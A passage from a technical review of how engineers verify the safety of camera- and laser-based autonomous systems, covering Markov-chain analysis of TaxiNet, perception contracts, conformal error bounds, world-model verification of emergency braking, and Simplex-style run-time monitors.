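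A recall of 67% thus leads to a success rate of 9% in this case, and the same table gives results for other speeds. The chance of stopping for the pedestrian generally falls as the starting speed rises, because a faster car covers more cells per step and has fewer opportunities to recover from a wrong label.

*Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that detectors do better on nearby objects. An ordinary confusion matrix doesn't reflect this because it combines all distances. In the two-chance example, using the average recall of 0.7 at both distances would give a crash probability of 0.09 instead of 0.08. The same paper notes that a car which stops for one pedestrian also stops for a group. Counting every missed member of the group as a separate error would therefore exaggerate the danger.

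### TaxiNet as a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to a real network, Boeing's TaxiNet, which estimates a taxiing plane's distance from the centreline and its heading. They divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, and built the tables from 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. This is the table for heading, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees:

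| True heading | Images | Reported as left | Reported as straight | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues' statement that the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking left for right, is nearly true for position but not for heading. The network made 8 such errors in position in about 7,000 images, but it reported 211 of the 1,972 right-heading images as left.

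Such an error can be serious, as the first two steps of the chain show. The plane starts on the centreline, heading straight, but the network often reports that it is heading left, and the controller then turns it right. Combining the tables for heading and position gives a 27% chance of a right turn in the first step, which leaves the plane to the right of the line and heading right. In the second step, there is a 3.7% chance that the network's errors make the controller turn right again, which in this model takes the plane past the 35-degree heading limit. The chance of exceeding the limit within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

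PRISM does this calculation for 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. FACT is far slower and could not get beyond a horizon setting of 4 within two hours. Even to reach 4, the researchers had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reporting a left heading as right. An error that didn't occur in 2,101 images can still have a true rate of up to about 0.14%. In the one case where they could compare results with and without such errors, leaving them out made very little difference.

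The model also makes the simplifying assumption that errors in position and heading are independent. If a hidden centreline makes both estimates worse, the two errors will occur together more often than the model predicts. The researchers leave validation of their models in hardware simulations to future work.

They also added a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal values match patterns that earlier accompanied wrong outputs. It accepted 82% of the images, and 76% of the headings on these were correct, compared with 70% without the guard. The computed failure probabilities also fell. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. In the model, the chance of ten straight rejections is 0.179¹⁰ for any one reading, about 1 in 30 million. But this calculation assumes that rejections are independent. If a shadow across the taxiway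 caused the first rejection, it will probably be in the next nine pictures as well.

### Bright and dark

Some causes of lasting errors, such as lighting, are easy to identify. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split Boeing's images by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They built a table for each lighting condition and used each table to build a Markov chain covering 20 steps of taxiing.

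They summarise each chain by two sets of numbers. For every starting state, b is the probability of failing during the 20 steps, and A holds the probabilities of ending in each safe state. If the plane taxis through one stretch and then another, the failure probabilities for the whole trip are

b₁ + A₁b₂.

The first term covers failures in the first stretch, and the second covers planes that survive that stretch but fail in the next. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds on a laptop. Engineers can then combine them to cover trips of any length with little extra work.

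The results below are for planes that start on the centreline and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | One table for all images | 0.307 |

The last row shows that the risk is 18 times higher in the dark than in bright light, a difference that a single table does not show. The single table's figure of 0.307 is still fairly close to the average over many trips. If the images are the same ones that Păsăreanu and colleagues used, the accuracy figures imply that about 57% of them were dark. If 57% of trips were entirely dark and the rest entirely bright, the average failure probability would be about 0.33. The main problem with the single table here is that nobody could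 use it to decide when the plane should taxi.

Watson and colleagues also analysed, in simulation, a model racing car that steers using laser data. Its controller is safe with perfect perception. With the real perception network, the car had at most a 7% chance of failing on a track of four right turns, but up to 34% on one of four left turns. A designer could therefore restrict the car to clockwise tracks until the network improves.

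Engineers often can't predict the order of conditions. For this case the paper has a rule that bounds the risk for any order. Suppose that planes whose starting positions satisfy some condition φ fail during a stretch with probability at most ε, whatever the lighting, and that the positions of the surviving planes satisfy φ again afterwards. After k stretches, the failure probability is then at most

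1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright light alone, the researchers could show this with ε = 0.01, which gives an upper bound of 9.6% over ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark, they used ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after only five stretches. That bound is valid but too weak to be useful. They warn readers to treat the probabilities with caution because they come from coarse models.

### What the network must get right

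An engineer can also leave the network out and calculate what the rest of the system needs from it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* does this for TaxiNet's controller and a simple model of the plane:

1. Check that the system meets the requirement when perception is perfect.
2. Let the perception component output anything at all, and find every sequence of true positions and outputs that leads to a violation.
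3. Trace each violation back to the last output that could have prevented it, and forbid that output at that point.
4. Keep all the sequences that remain.

The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, because a perception component satisfies it exactly when the complete system meets the requirement. For the car with two chances to detect the obstacle, the weakest assumption is that the detector reports it at least once. Requiring the detector to report it both times would be stricter than necessary.

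For TaxiNet, the method yields conditions that apply to single images. If the plane is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centreline and heading more than about 12 degrees to the right, the conditions allow the network to misplace it in the centre or misreport its heading as straight, but not both. Each permitted answer makes the controller turn left, which is the only safe action there. Boeing uses these conditions to help set requirements for its networks.

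The assumptions stay small relative to the system. When distance is divided into 3 ranges, the controller and plane together have 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges, the controller and plane have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

According to the paper, proving that the camera and network satisfy the assumption is infeasible because nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely enough. Engineers can still test the assumption on labelled images, or have a program check it while the plane moves. The plane's true position is unknown during taxiing, so this check uses a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the network's outputs. Analysis with PRISM confirmed that, in the model, the plane never breaks a limit if it stops as soon as the check fails. But the probability that the check fails approaches 1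 as the trip gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network.

The output-only check would be hard to transfer to a braking system. In the TaxiNet model, the plane starts in a known position and moves exactly as commanded, so the sequence of past outputs determines where it is. But a braking system can't use past outputs to determine whether a pedestrian has just stepped into the road, because the detector reports nothing both when the road is empty and when it misses someone.

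### Errors that last

All of these chains draw a new output from the table at every step, regardless of the previous output. In the example by Badithela and colleagues, the label can therefore switch between "pedestrian" and "empty" even though the pedestrian doesn't move. Real misses tend to last longer, as when BEVFusion went 16 seconds without a matching detection.

In the two-chance example, the detector misses an obstacle 40% of the time at long range and 20% of the time at close range. If the misses are independent, it misses the obstacle both times with probability 0.08. But if every obstacle it misses at close range is one it also missed at long range, that probability is 0.2, which is 2.5 times as high, even though the table is the same in both cases.

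Treating errors as independent draws can understate or overstate the risk. It understates the risk when one correct output is enough for safety, because the chain gives the car many separate chances to get one. It can overstate the risk when safety requires a run of correct outputs. The fast car in the pavement example needs ten suitable labels in a row. If the first label always persisted, the car would stop correctly with probability 10/15, or 67%, compared with 9% under independence. An engineer therefore can't tell whether the result is too optimistic or too pessimistic without looking at how the controller uses the outputs.

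One remedy is to add the previous detection result to each state of the chain and estimate separate miss rates after a miss and after a detection. Suppose the detector misses the near obstacle 40% of the time after a far miss, but only about 7% of the time after a far detection. Near recall is still 0.8 overall, but the probability of missing the obstacle at both distances is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Estimating these rates requires recordings of whole approaches rather than separate images.

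One step of memory may still be too little. If every miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance that a miss starts a run of at least 160 is about 1 in 19 million. BEVFusion's failure would be practically impossible under such a chain. Some obstacles are probably hard to detect throughout an approach, and the model needs a separate state for them. Separate tables for bright and dark images serve the same purpose, but only for causes that someone has thought of and labelled. Within each lighting condition, Watson and colleagues still draw each error independently.

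Engineers can also avoid assuming anything about how errors are related. The probability of missing an obstacle every time can't exceed the lowest miss rate at any single distance, which is 0.2 in the example. If this bound is low enough, engineers don't need to know whether the errors are independent. Usually it won't be, because even a detector with 99% recall at its best distance would have a bound of 1 crash in 100 approaches.

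### When conditions change

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of images. Fog changes that distribution and can make a detector miss far more objects, as it did in the simulations by Fan and colleagues. If fog lowered the two recalls in the braking example from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.5, the crash probability would be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This value is outside the interval from 0.03 to 0.15 because the interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of images of the original conditions. Collecting more clear-weather images would narrow the interval but wouldn't make it account for fog.

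A table for fog would solve this problem if engineers have enough foggy images and know how often the car will drive in fog. Gradual changes are harder to model. Watson and colleagues have tables for bright and dark conditions but none for the light levels in between, and they leave continuous changes to future work.

The table can also go out of date when only the controller changes. TaxiNet's "straight" row covers headings from about 12 degrees left to 12 degrees right. If most of the test images in that row show a plane within 2 degrees of the centreline's direction, its error rates apply to a plane that holds its course well. A new controller that lets the plane swing by 10 degrees would produce different images in the same row, probably with a different error rate. Engineers would then have to measure the error rates again or divide the headings more finely.

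## Bounding perception errors and modelling the camera

A failure probability calculated from a confusion matrix depends on how often errors occur and on whether they occur together. Engineers can avoid having to determine whether errors occur together by proving that the car is safe for every sequence of errors in which each error stays below a bound. They then need evidence that the real network's errors stay within the bound. Alternatively, they can use a model of the camera to generate images, and prove that the car is safe for every image the model can produce.

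### Braking with a 2-metre error

The car from the earlier examples travels at 20 metres a second and needs 29 metres to stop. Suppose its estimate of the distance to an obstacle is always within 2 metres of the truth. When the true distance is 29 metres, the estimate could be as high as 31 metres, so the controller has to start braking when the estimate falls to 31 metres.

That is still too late for a camera that takes ten frames a second, because the car travels 2 metres between frames. If the true distance is 29.1 metres and the estimate is 31.1, the controller doesn't brake, and in the next frame the obstacle is only 27.1 metres away. The controller should therefore brake at an estimate of 33 metres. In the last frame before the 29-metre point, the obstacle is always less than 31 metres away, so the estimate is below 33 and the car brakes in time. To stay 5 metres from the obstacle,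 the controller would have to brake at an estimate of 38 metres.

The estimate can also be too low, in which case the car might brake at a true distance of 35 metres and stop 6 metres short of the obstacle. With an error bound of e metres, the car must brake when the estimate is 31 + e metres, and it may stop up to 2e + 2 metres short. With a 10-metre bound, it could stop 22 metres short.

The detector gives no distance estimate for an obstacle it misses, so a bound on the estimate needs a limit on misses too. If the detector can miss the obstacle in up to three consecutive frames, the car may travel another 6 metres before it gets an estimate, and the braking threshold rises to 39 metres. Allowing for a miss as long as BEVFusion's, which lasted 16 seconds, would raise the braking threshold by 320 metres instead of 6.

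### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's research group at the University of Illinois developed this kind of reasoning into a general method. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe the closed loop by

x′ = f(x, g(h(x, e))).

Here x is the current state, such as distance and speed, and e stands for the surroundings, such as light and fog. The perception component h produces an output, the controller g turns it into a command, and f gives the next state x′. Let R be a set of safe states that the car would never leave if perception were perfect. A perception contract M assigns a set of permitted outputs to each state and has to meet two conditions:

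- Conformance: h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every x in R and every e within the stated conditions.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) lies in R for every x in R and every output y in M(x).

If both hold, a car that starts in R is still in R after one step, and so after any number of steps. In the braking example, M allows every estimate within 2 metres of the true distance. Engineers can prove correctness with existing tools because it involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion. The evidence for conformance, which involves the camera and the network, has so far come from data.

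The group's early version of the method, in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), works as follows:

1. Run the network on images from many states and conditions, and divide the states into regions.
2. In each region, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's output from the true value. This captures systematic errors, such as distances that are always 5% too short.
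3. Find the largest set of outputs around the prediction that keeps the system safe.
4. Put this set in place of the network and check the system with CBMC, a model checker for C programs.
5. Count how often the network's actual outputs fall inside the set.

The data determine the centre of each set and the safety requirement determines its size, so a contract can be correct even if a bad network often violates it. Hsieh and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a lane-keeping car and on a robot that drives between rows of crops. Over 90% of the network's outputs met the contract under some conditions, but the match was poor in certain parts of the state space. They attribute the poor match to a strict requirement that had to hold again after every step.

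At ten frames a second, a network with a 90% match would still break the contract about once a second on average. In the braking example, the car loses at most 2 metres to one bad frame, so it might still stop in time, but the proof would no longer apply.

### How conformal prediction sets the bound

Engineers can also start by deriving a bound from the network's measured errors, then check whether the car is safe when errors stay within that bound. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deriving bounds that hold with a stated probability.

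Suppose engineers measure the distance error on 99 images and sort the errors by size. They use the 95th smallest, say 1.8 metres, as the bound. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 95, and so no larger than 1.8 metres, is 95%. With n measured errors and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

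k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This works for any network and any distribution of errors, but it requires the old and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If the 99 images show clear weather and the new one shows fog, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only one image at a time, so it is much weaker for a whole approach to an obstacle. Over ten frames, the chance that at least one error exceeds a 95% bound could be as high as 50%.

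Engineers can avoid this problem by treating each approach as a single data point. They record 99 approaches, take the largest error from each, and use the 95th smallest of these as the bound. The bound then has a 95% chance of holding throughout a new approach, regardless of how the errors within it are related. A probability of 99.9% would require at least 999 recorded approaches. As with a confusion matrix, a new controller would require new recordings.

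*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses different error bounds for different states and combines them with a calculation of where the system can go. This helps when errors grow with distance. If the estimate can be wrong by 6 metres at 60 metres but only by 2 metres at 30, a single 6-metre bound would make the car brake at 37 metres, when it could wait until 33 with separate bounds. The paper also criticises an earlier analysis for choosing its error bound by hand, because such a bound can't support a formal guarantee.

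Another kind of bound covers the gaps between measured states. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) adds a margin to the errors on the training data. The margin depends on how densely the data cover the states and on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the error can change from one state to the next. If the error is 0.5 metres at 30 metres and can change by at most 0.8 metres per metre travelled, it is at most 0.9 metres at 30.5 metres. The constant is hard to know. An abrupt failure between two measured states, such as the isolated misclassifications in the braking studies, would make its true value far larger than the value estimated from the data.

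### Assuming the worst distance

A contract specifies which estimates are possible at a given true distance. A moving car has the opposite problem, because it has the estimate and needs to know the distance. Engineers can reverse the contract to get

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y lies in M(x).

With a 2-metre error bound, an estimate of 33 metres means that the obstacle is between 31 and 35 metres away. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such sets of possible true values from data for a quadcopter that lands using a camera. A controller that used these sets landed the quadcopter safely, while a baseline controller without them failed.

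Miao and colleagues use the reversed contract to correct perception while the car is driving. Their method selects the most dangerous state in the set and passes it to the ordinary controller as if it were the true state. In the example, the controller would receive 31 metres. The engineers don't have to redesign the controller, but they need a risk score for which any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

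They tested this in the CARLA simulator on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. The car used two standard networks, YOLOv8n for vehicles and LaneNet for lanes, together with a depth camera. To learn the reversed contract, they drove for three hours in 20 weather settings and collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs. They then tested every combination of three roads, six weather settings and three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios.

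All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With the real networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the average completion time by 2.8%. In the 12 that remained unsafe, the true state had at some point been outside the learned set, so the condition for the proof did not hold. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

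The correction's success depended heavily on the controller. All three controllers used the same networks and the same learned set, but the correction made one safe in all 15 of its unsafe scenarios, another in 12 and the third in only 6.

Missed objects are harder for this method to handle, because a car that always assumed there might be an undetected vehicle just ahead would never move. The contract therefore has to rule out misses within some distance, and conformance then depends on the detector never missing a vehicle that close.

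### One time step with a modelled camera

A camera model is a network that takes a state, such as the distance to an obstacle, and produces the image a camera would record in that state. Engineers connect it to the perception network and the controller to form one large network that maps a state to a brake command. A verifier can bound this network's output as it would any other network's. Adding the vehicle's motion gives the reachable set, which contains every state the car can reach from given starting states.

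*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) introduced an emergency-braking benchmark of this kind. The car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, at up to 30 metres a second. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, each spanning 0.6 metres in distance and 0.3 metres a second in speed. In the version with 20 control steps a second, the car slows at 2.53 + 5.40u m/s², where the brake command u is between 0 and 1.

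Take the cell with distances from 30 to 30.6 metres and speeds from 15 to 15.3 metres a second. One time step of 0.05 seconds goes like this, with invented outputs for the two networks:

1. The verifier computes a lowest and highest value for every pixel, over all distances in the cell and all permitted lighting.
2. It passes these ranges through the perception network and gets distance estimates between 29 and 32 metres.
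3. It passes the estimates and speeds through the controller and gets brake commands between 0.4 and 0.6, which means a deceleration of 4.69 to 5.77 m/s².
4. It applies the equations of motion. The new distance is between 30 − 15.3 × 0.05 = 29.2 metres and 30.6 − 15 × 0.05 = 29.9 metres. The new speed is between 15 − 5.77 × 0.05 = 14.7 and 15.3 − 4.69 × 0.05 = 15.1 metres a second.

The verifier repeats this with the new ranges. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed reaches zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive. Every step allows all images within the ranges, regardless of earlier images, so the proof covers both persistent and flickering errors.

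The ranges tend to widen, though. In the example, the speed range grows from 0.30 to about 0.35 metres a second in a single step, and a run can have more than 200 steps. Part of this growth is artificial, because the verifier does not record which speeds go with which distances. Cai and colleagues reduce it by joining several time steps into one network and analysing them together. On the braking benchmark, the earlier method they compared with could not prove any state safe.

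### World models

Cai and colleagues model the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), as the cGAN benchmark does. The network uses random numbers to vary its images of the same state. These numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which lighting or weather a given range of them covers.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random numbers from its model, which then produces exactly one image for each state. Training gives more weight to a pixel if covering the area around it changes the controller's action, and penalizes the model if its image leads to a different action than the original would. The images are 96 by 96 pixels. The researchers tested the model on braking in CARLA and on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered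 car up a hill, and swinging up a pendulum. The verifier had a fixed time on an ordinary processor to prove either that the requirement holds or that it is violated, for as many starting states as possible.

| Task | Time limit | Starting states left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 400 s | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 400 s | 4.3% |
| Pole on a cart | 800 s | 8.2% |
| Braking | 800 s | 55.6% |

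The braking test was narrow. Each run lasted two seconds and began with the car travelling at about 22 kilometres an hour, 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle.

The model's image errors were 3 to 17 times smaller than a GAN's, and the computed ranges of the robustness value were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. For braking, however, the car's path with model images differed from its path with CARLA images by 4.5% of the state range, only slightly better than the GAN's 5.3%. A proof with this model also doesn't cover changes in lighting, because the model produces only one image for each state.

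*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores the variation but ties it to a physical quantity. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, that quantity is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The model has 28,591 parameters, produces 32-by-32-pixel images and trains in about 30 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues first simulate each cell to look for collisions, then try to prove the remaining cells safe. They also work backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them.

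| Camera model | Verification by | GPU-hours | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Nearly all of the 1,825 undecided cells are ones the researchers have not yet analysed. They estimate that finishing the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, or five months on one graphics card.

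Many of the decided cells depend little on the camera. The simulated car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the controller doesn't brake, and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. By a rough calculation, 39% of the starting states are safe without any braking, and in 32% even full braking can't prevent a collision. The images can affect the outcome only in the remaining 29%, or about 2,900 cells. If most of the undecided cells are among these, as seems likely, the colour analysis has so far decided fewer than half of the cells that depend on perception.

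Akinwande and colleagues also compared images from their world model with those from a colour GAN that had more than 100 times as many parameters. On a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical images, the world model scored 0.82 and the GAN 0.49. The world model had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from other drives in the same simulated setup as the test frames and received the true height of the sun.

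The colour result also depends on replacing the benchmark's original perception network, which uses attention, a mechanism that verifiers can bound only loosely. In ten GPU-hours, the researchers proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's distance estimates had an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional network. An engineer might therefore have to choose between the more accurate network and the one that is easier to verify.

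The camera can also be modelled without a learned image generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a scene into its objects, calculates how each one moves in the picture as the state changes, and combines the results into bounds for every pixel. The paper tests this on simple control tasks, including the cart and the pendulum. Calculating the appearance of a street this way would be much harder.

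### Controllers that allow for visual error

In most of this work, engineers check whether an existing controller tolerates the errors. They can also design the controller around the error bound. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this with system-level synthesis, a method from control theory that sets how strongly each error may affect the vehicle's later movements and then derives the control rule from that choice. For linear motion, this makes the search for a good controller a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably.

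The method then adds a margin to every safety limit. Suppose the planned path passes 1 metre from a parked car, and the perception errors in three earlier frames can push the vehicle sideways by up to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres. Together, these errors can push the vehicle at most 0.6 metres off its path, so it stays at least 0.4 metres from the car. The method plans the path and the control rule together, so it can choose a route where the camera works better.

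Leeman and colleagues use a pre-trained vision network to reduce each image to a few numbers, then fit a curve that lies above most of the errors measured on calibration images. The bound held at 91.4% of the test states with 50 calibration images and at 99% with 500. They say the same vision network can be used in a new place with only a new error curve.

In one simulation, a car had to cross a car park watched by an overhead camera whose view of the middle was almost completely blocked. The new controller drove around the blocked area. It violated a safety limit in 1.6% of 750 runs, compared with 6.5% for a controller that planned as if perception were perfect. The proof rules out violations if its assumptions hold, so some assumption, possibly the error bound, must have failed in those runs. The researchers also drove a small wheeled robot through an office three times without a collision,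 but three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

### From the camera model to a real camera

The researchers trained and checked both world models on simulated images. The "real camera" that Geng and colleagues compare their model with is the simulator's camera. Both papers state that their proofs hold only for the system with the modelled camera and that they measure the camera model's accuracy only by experiment.

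Photographs taken at known distances would provide a more direct link. Engineers could run the perception network on each photograph and on the model's image for the same state, then compare the two distance estimates. If the estimates never differed by more than 0.5 metres, the verifier could widen the range in step 2 by 0.5 metres at each end. The proof would then also cover the real camera, as long as the 0.5-metre bound held. That bound is a kind of perception contract, and the evidence for it would come from sampled conditions and rest on the same assumption of exchangeable data. For future work, Geng and colleagues suggest a related statistical bound on how far the car's path with the model differs from its real path.

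The braking benchmarks are also much simpler than a street. There is always exactly one obstacle, it never moves, and the perception network only has to estimate its distance. The network never has to decide whether there is an obstacle, which is where the detectors in the earlier examples failed. The image is also tiny. A car 34 metres away that is 38 pixels wide in a KITTI image would be about one pixel wide if the same view were shrunk to 32 pixels across, although cropping can make it somewhat larger.

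More complex scenes would quickly increase the computation needed. A pedestrian who can move in two directions adds two positions and two speeds to the state. With 100 steps for each quantity, the grid would grow from 10,000 cells to a trillion. Verifiers can merge cells that are easy to decide, but Geng and colleagues' braking test varied only four quantities and still left more than half of the starting states undecided.

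Perception contracts scale better, because the proof doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network. Miao and colleagues could therefore use full-size networks on curved roads in fog and rain. Their contract had to hold for only a few outputs: the car's heading, its position in the lane and the distance to one vehicle ahead. On a busy street, it would have to cover every nearby road user, including those the detector doesn't report. All of their data came from a simulator, so the results don't show how often the contract would hold on a real road.

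## Checking the assumptions on the road

A proof that a car stops in time may assume that distance errors stay below 2 metres, that the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² and that the weather resembles that in the training images. Engineers can't know before a trip that these assumptions will hold throughout. They can use run-time assurance, in which the car checks some of them as it drives and switches to a simpler controller when a check fails.

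### When the fallback has to take over

Most run-time assurance follows the Simplex design, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a design with an advanced controller, a safe controller and a decision module. The advanced controller performs well but has no safety proof. The safe controller is slower or clumsier, but engineers have proved that it keeps the vehicle in a safe region. The decision module checks the vehicle's state at regular intervals and gives control to the safe controller when necessary. Nobody has to verify the advanced controller, so it can contain a neural network of any size. Engineers instead have to verify the safe controller and the decision module's monitoring and switching, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains.

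The switch has to happen while the safe controller can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the safe controller keeps the vehicle in recoverable states from that state on. The car from the earlier examples travels at 20 metres a second, needs 29 metres to stop and must stay 5 metres from an obstacle, so it can recover as long as the obstacle is at least 34 metres away. But a decision module that waits until the obstacle is 34 metres away will usually switch too late, because the car keeps moving between checks. In the worst case, the advanced controller is accelerating, here at 3 m/s².

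| Time until the fallback acts | Distance covered | Speed reached | Distance needed to stop | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 20.0 m/s | 29.0 m | 34.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.0 m | 20.3 m/s | 29.8 m | 36.8 m |
| 0.2 s | 4.1 m | 20.6 m/s | 30.6 m | 39.7 m |

In Desai and colleagues' design, the system switches away from the advanced controller if any action by that controller could take the vehicle out of the safe region within two monitoring periods. With a check every 0.1 seconds, two periods last 0.2 seconds, which is the case shown in the last row of the table.

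Control also has to return to the advanced controller at some point. If the car switched back as soon as braking had made its state slightly safer, the two controllers could alternate many times a second. To avoid this, SOTER waits until the vehicle is well inside the safe region. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time instead.

The safety guarantee depends on knowing which states are recoverable, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies as the constraint on safe switching. If a wet road halves the car's deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 54 metres to stop, and switching to the safe controller at 39.7 metres no longer prevents the collision. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee is also lost if an operating-system fault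 stops the decision module or the safe controller.

Desai and colleagues state the assumption that matters most for a braking system. They test their method on a surveillance drone that is given the position of every obstacle in advance, and they trust the software that estimates the drone's own state. A car's decision module needs a source for the distance to the obstacle. If that source is the detector, the module won't switch for a pedestrian that the detector has missed.

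### A second opinion from geometry

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the safe side of the system its own way of finding obstacles. An ordinary program takes the points measured by a laser scanner, removes those on the ground and groups the rest into obstacles. It doesn't classify the obstacles, so nobody has to define a pedestrian. If the program finds an obstacle in the car's way that the learned detector missed, the car brakes to a stop.

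The program can be analysed because it follows simple geometric rules. Under stated conditions it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, it would detect anything at least 44 centimetres high at 34 metres, which is enough for the car in the example. It would detect an object 30 centimetres high only from 20 metres. To stop 5 metres short of that object, the car could travel at no more than about 14 metres a second. The formula therefore turns a limit of the sensor into a speed limit.

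Real crashes give some support for focusing on missed obstacles. Bansal and colleagues examined four fatal crashes that had public investigation reports. In three of them, the driving system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier ahead. The fourth was the Tempe crash. They excluded many other fatal crashes for lack of public reports, and they warn that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

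A car that stops for every obstacle in view is hard to use in traffic. *Synergistic Simplex*, by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), lets the safety program use the learned system's lane markings, so the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. They prove that this preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles if lane detection works correctly and is independent of obstacle detection.

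Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions, but such functions can still fail together. In their test system, the obstacle and lane outputs come from one network that processes the same camera and laser data, so glare or a fault in that network could hide an obstacle and misplace the lane at once. The guarantee doesn't cover such double failures. Bansal and colleagues also assume that every sensor works and that obstacles are stationary, though obstacles moving away cause no difficulty. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks across the road, as in Tempe.

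### Recognising unfamiliar images

Another kind of monitor watches for camera images that differ from the training images, since a network's measured error rate may not apply to them. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this on emergency braking in the CARLA simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a second network monitored the images:

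1. The monitor compresses each image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it usually rebuilds an unfamiliar image less accurately.
2. It compares the rebuilding error with the errors on 2,040 other ordinary images. The share of those images with an equal or larger error is the p-value, which is small for a strange image.
3. It repeats this with several slightly different codes and combines the p-values into one score, M, which is large if many of them are small.
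4. It keeps a running total, S, which grows by log M − δ in every frame but never falls below zero. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ.

The running total prevents a single odd frame from causing an alarm. In one setting, δ was 6 and τ was 156. If log M were 2 in ordinary frames, the total would stay at zero. If heavy rain raised log M to 20, the total would grow by 14 per frame and cross the threshold after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds.

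Cai and Koutsoukos trained the distance network on images with light rain, at levels up to 20 on a scale of 100. Its average error on such images was 0.56 metres. They then simulated 200 approaches at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, and in 92 of them the rain rose above 20. In one of these, the distance error reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the vehicle ahead. The researchers tried 12 settings of two monitors, the one described here and a faster one that measures how far an image lies from the typical training image. Every setting detected the heavier rain in all 92 approaches and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108. The average detection delay was between 12 and 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.05 seconds.

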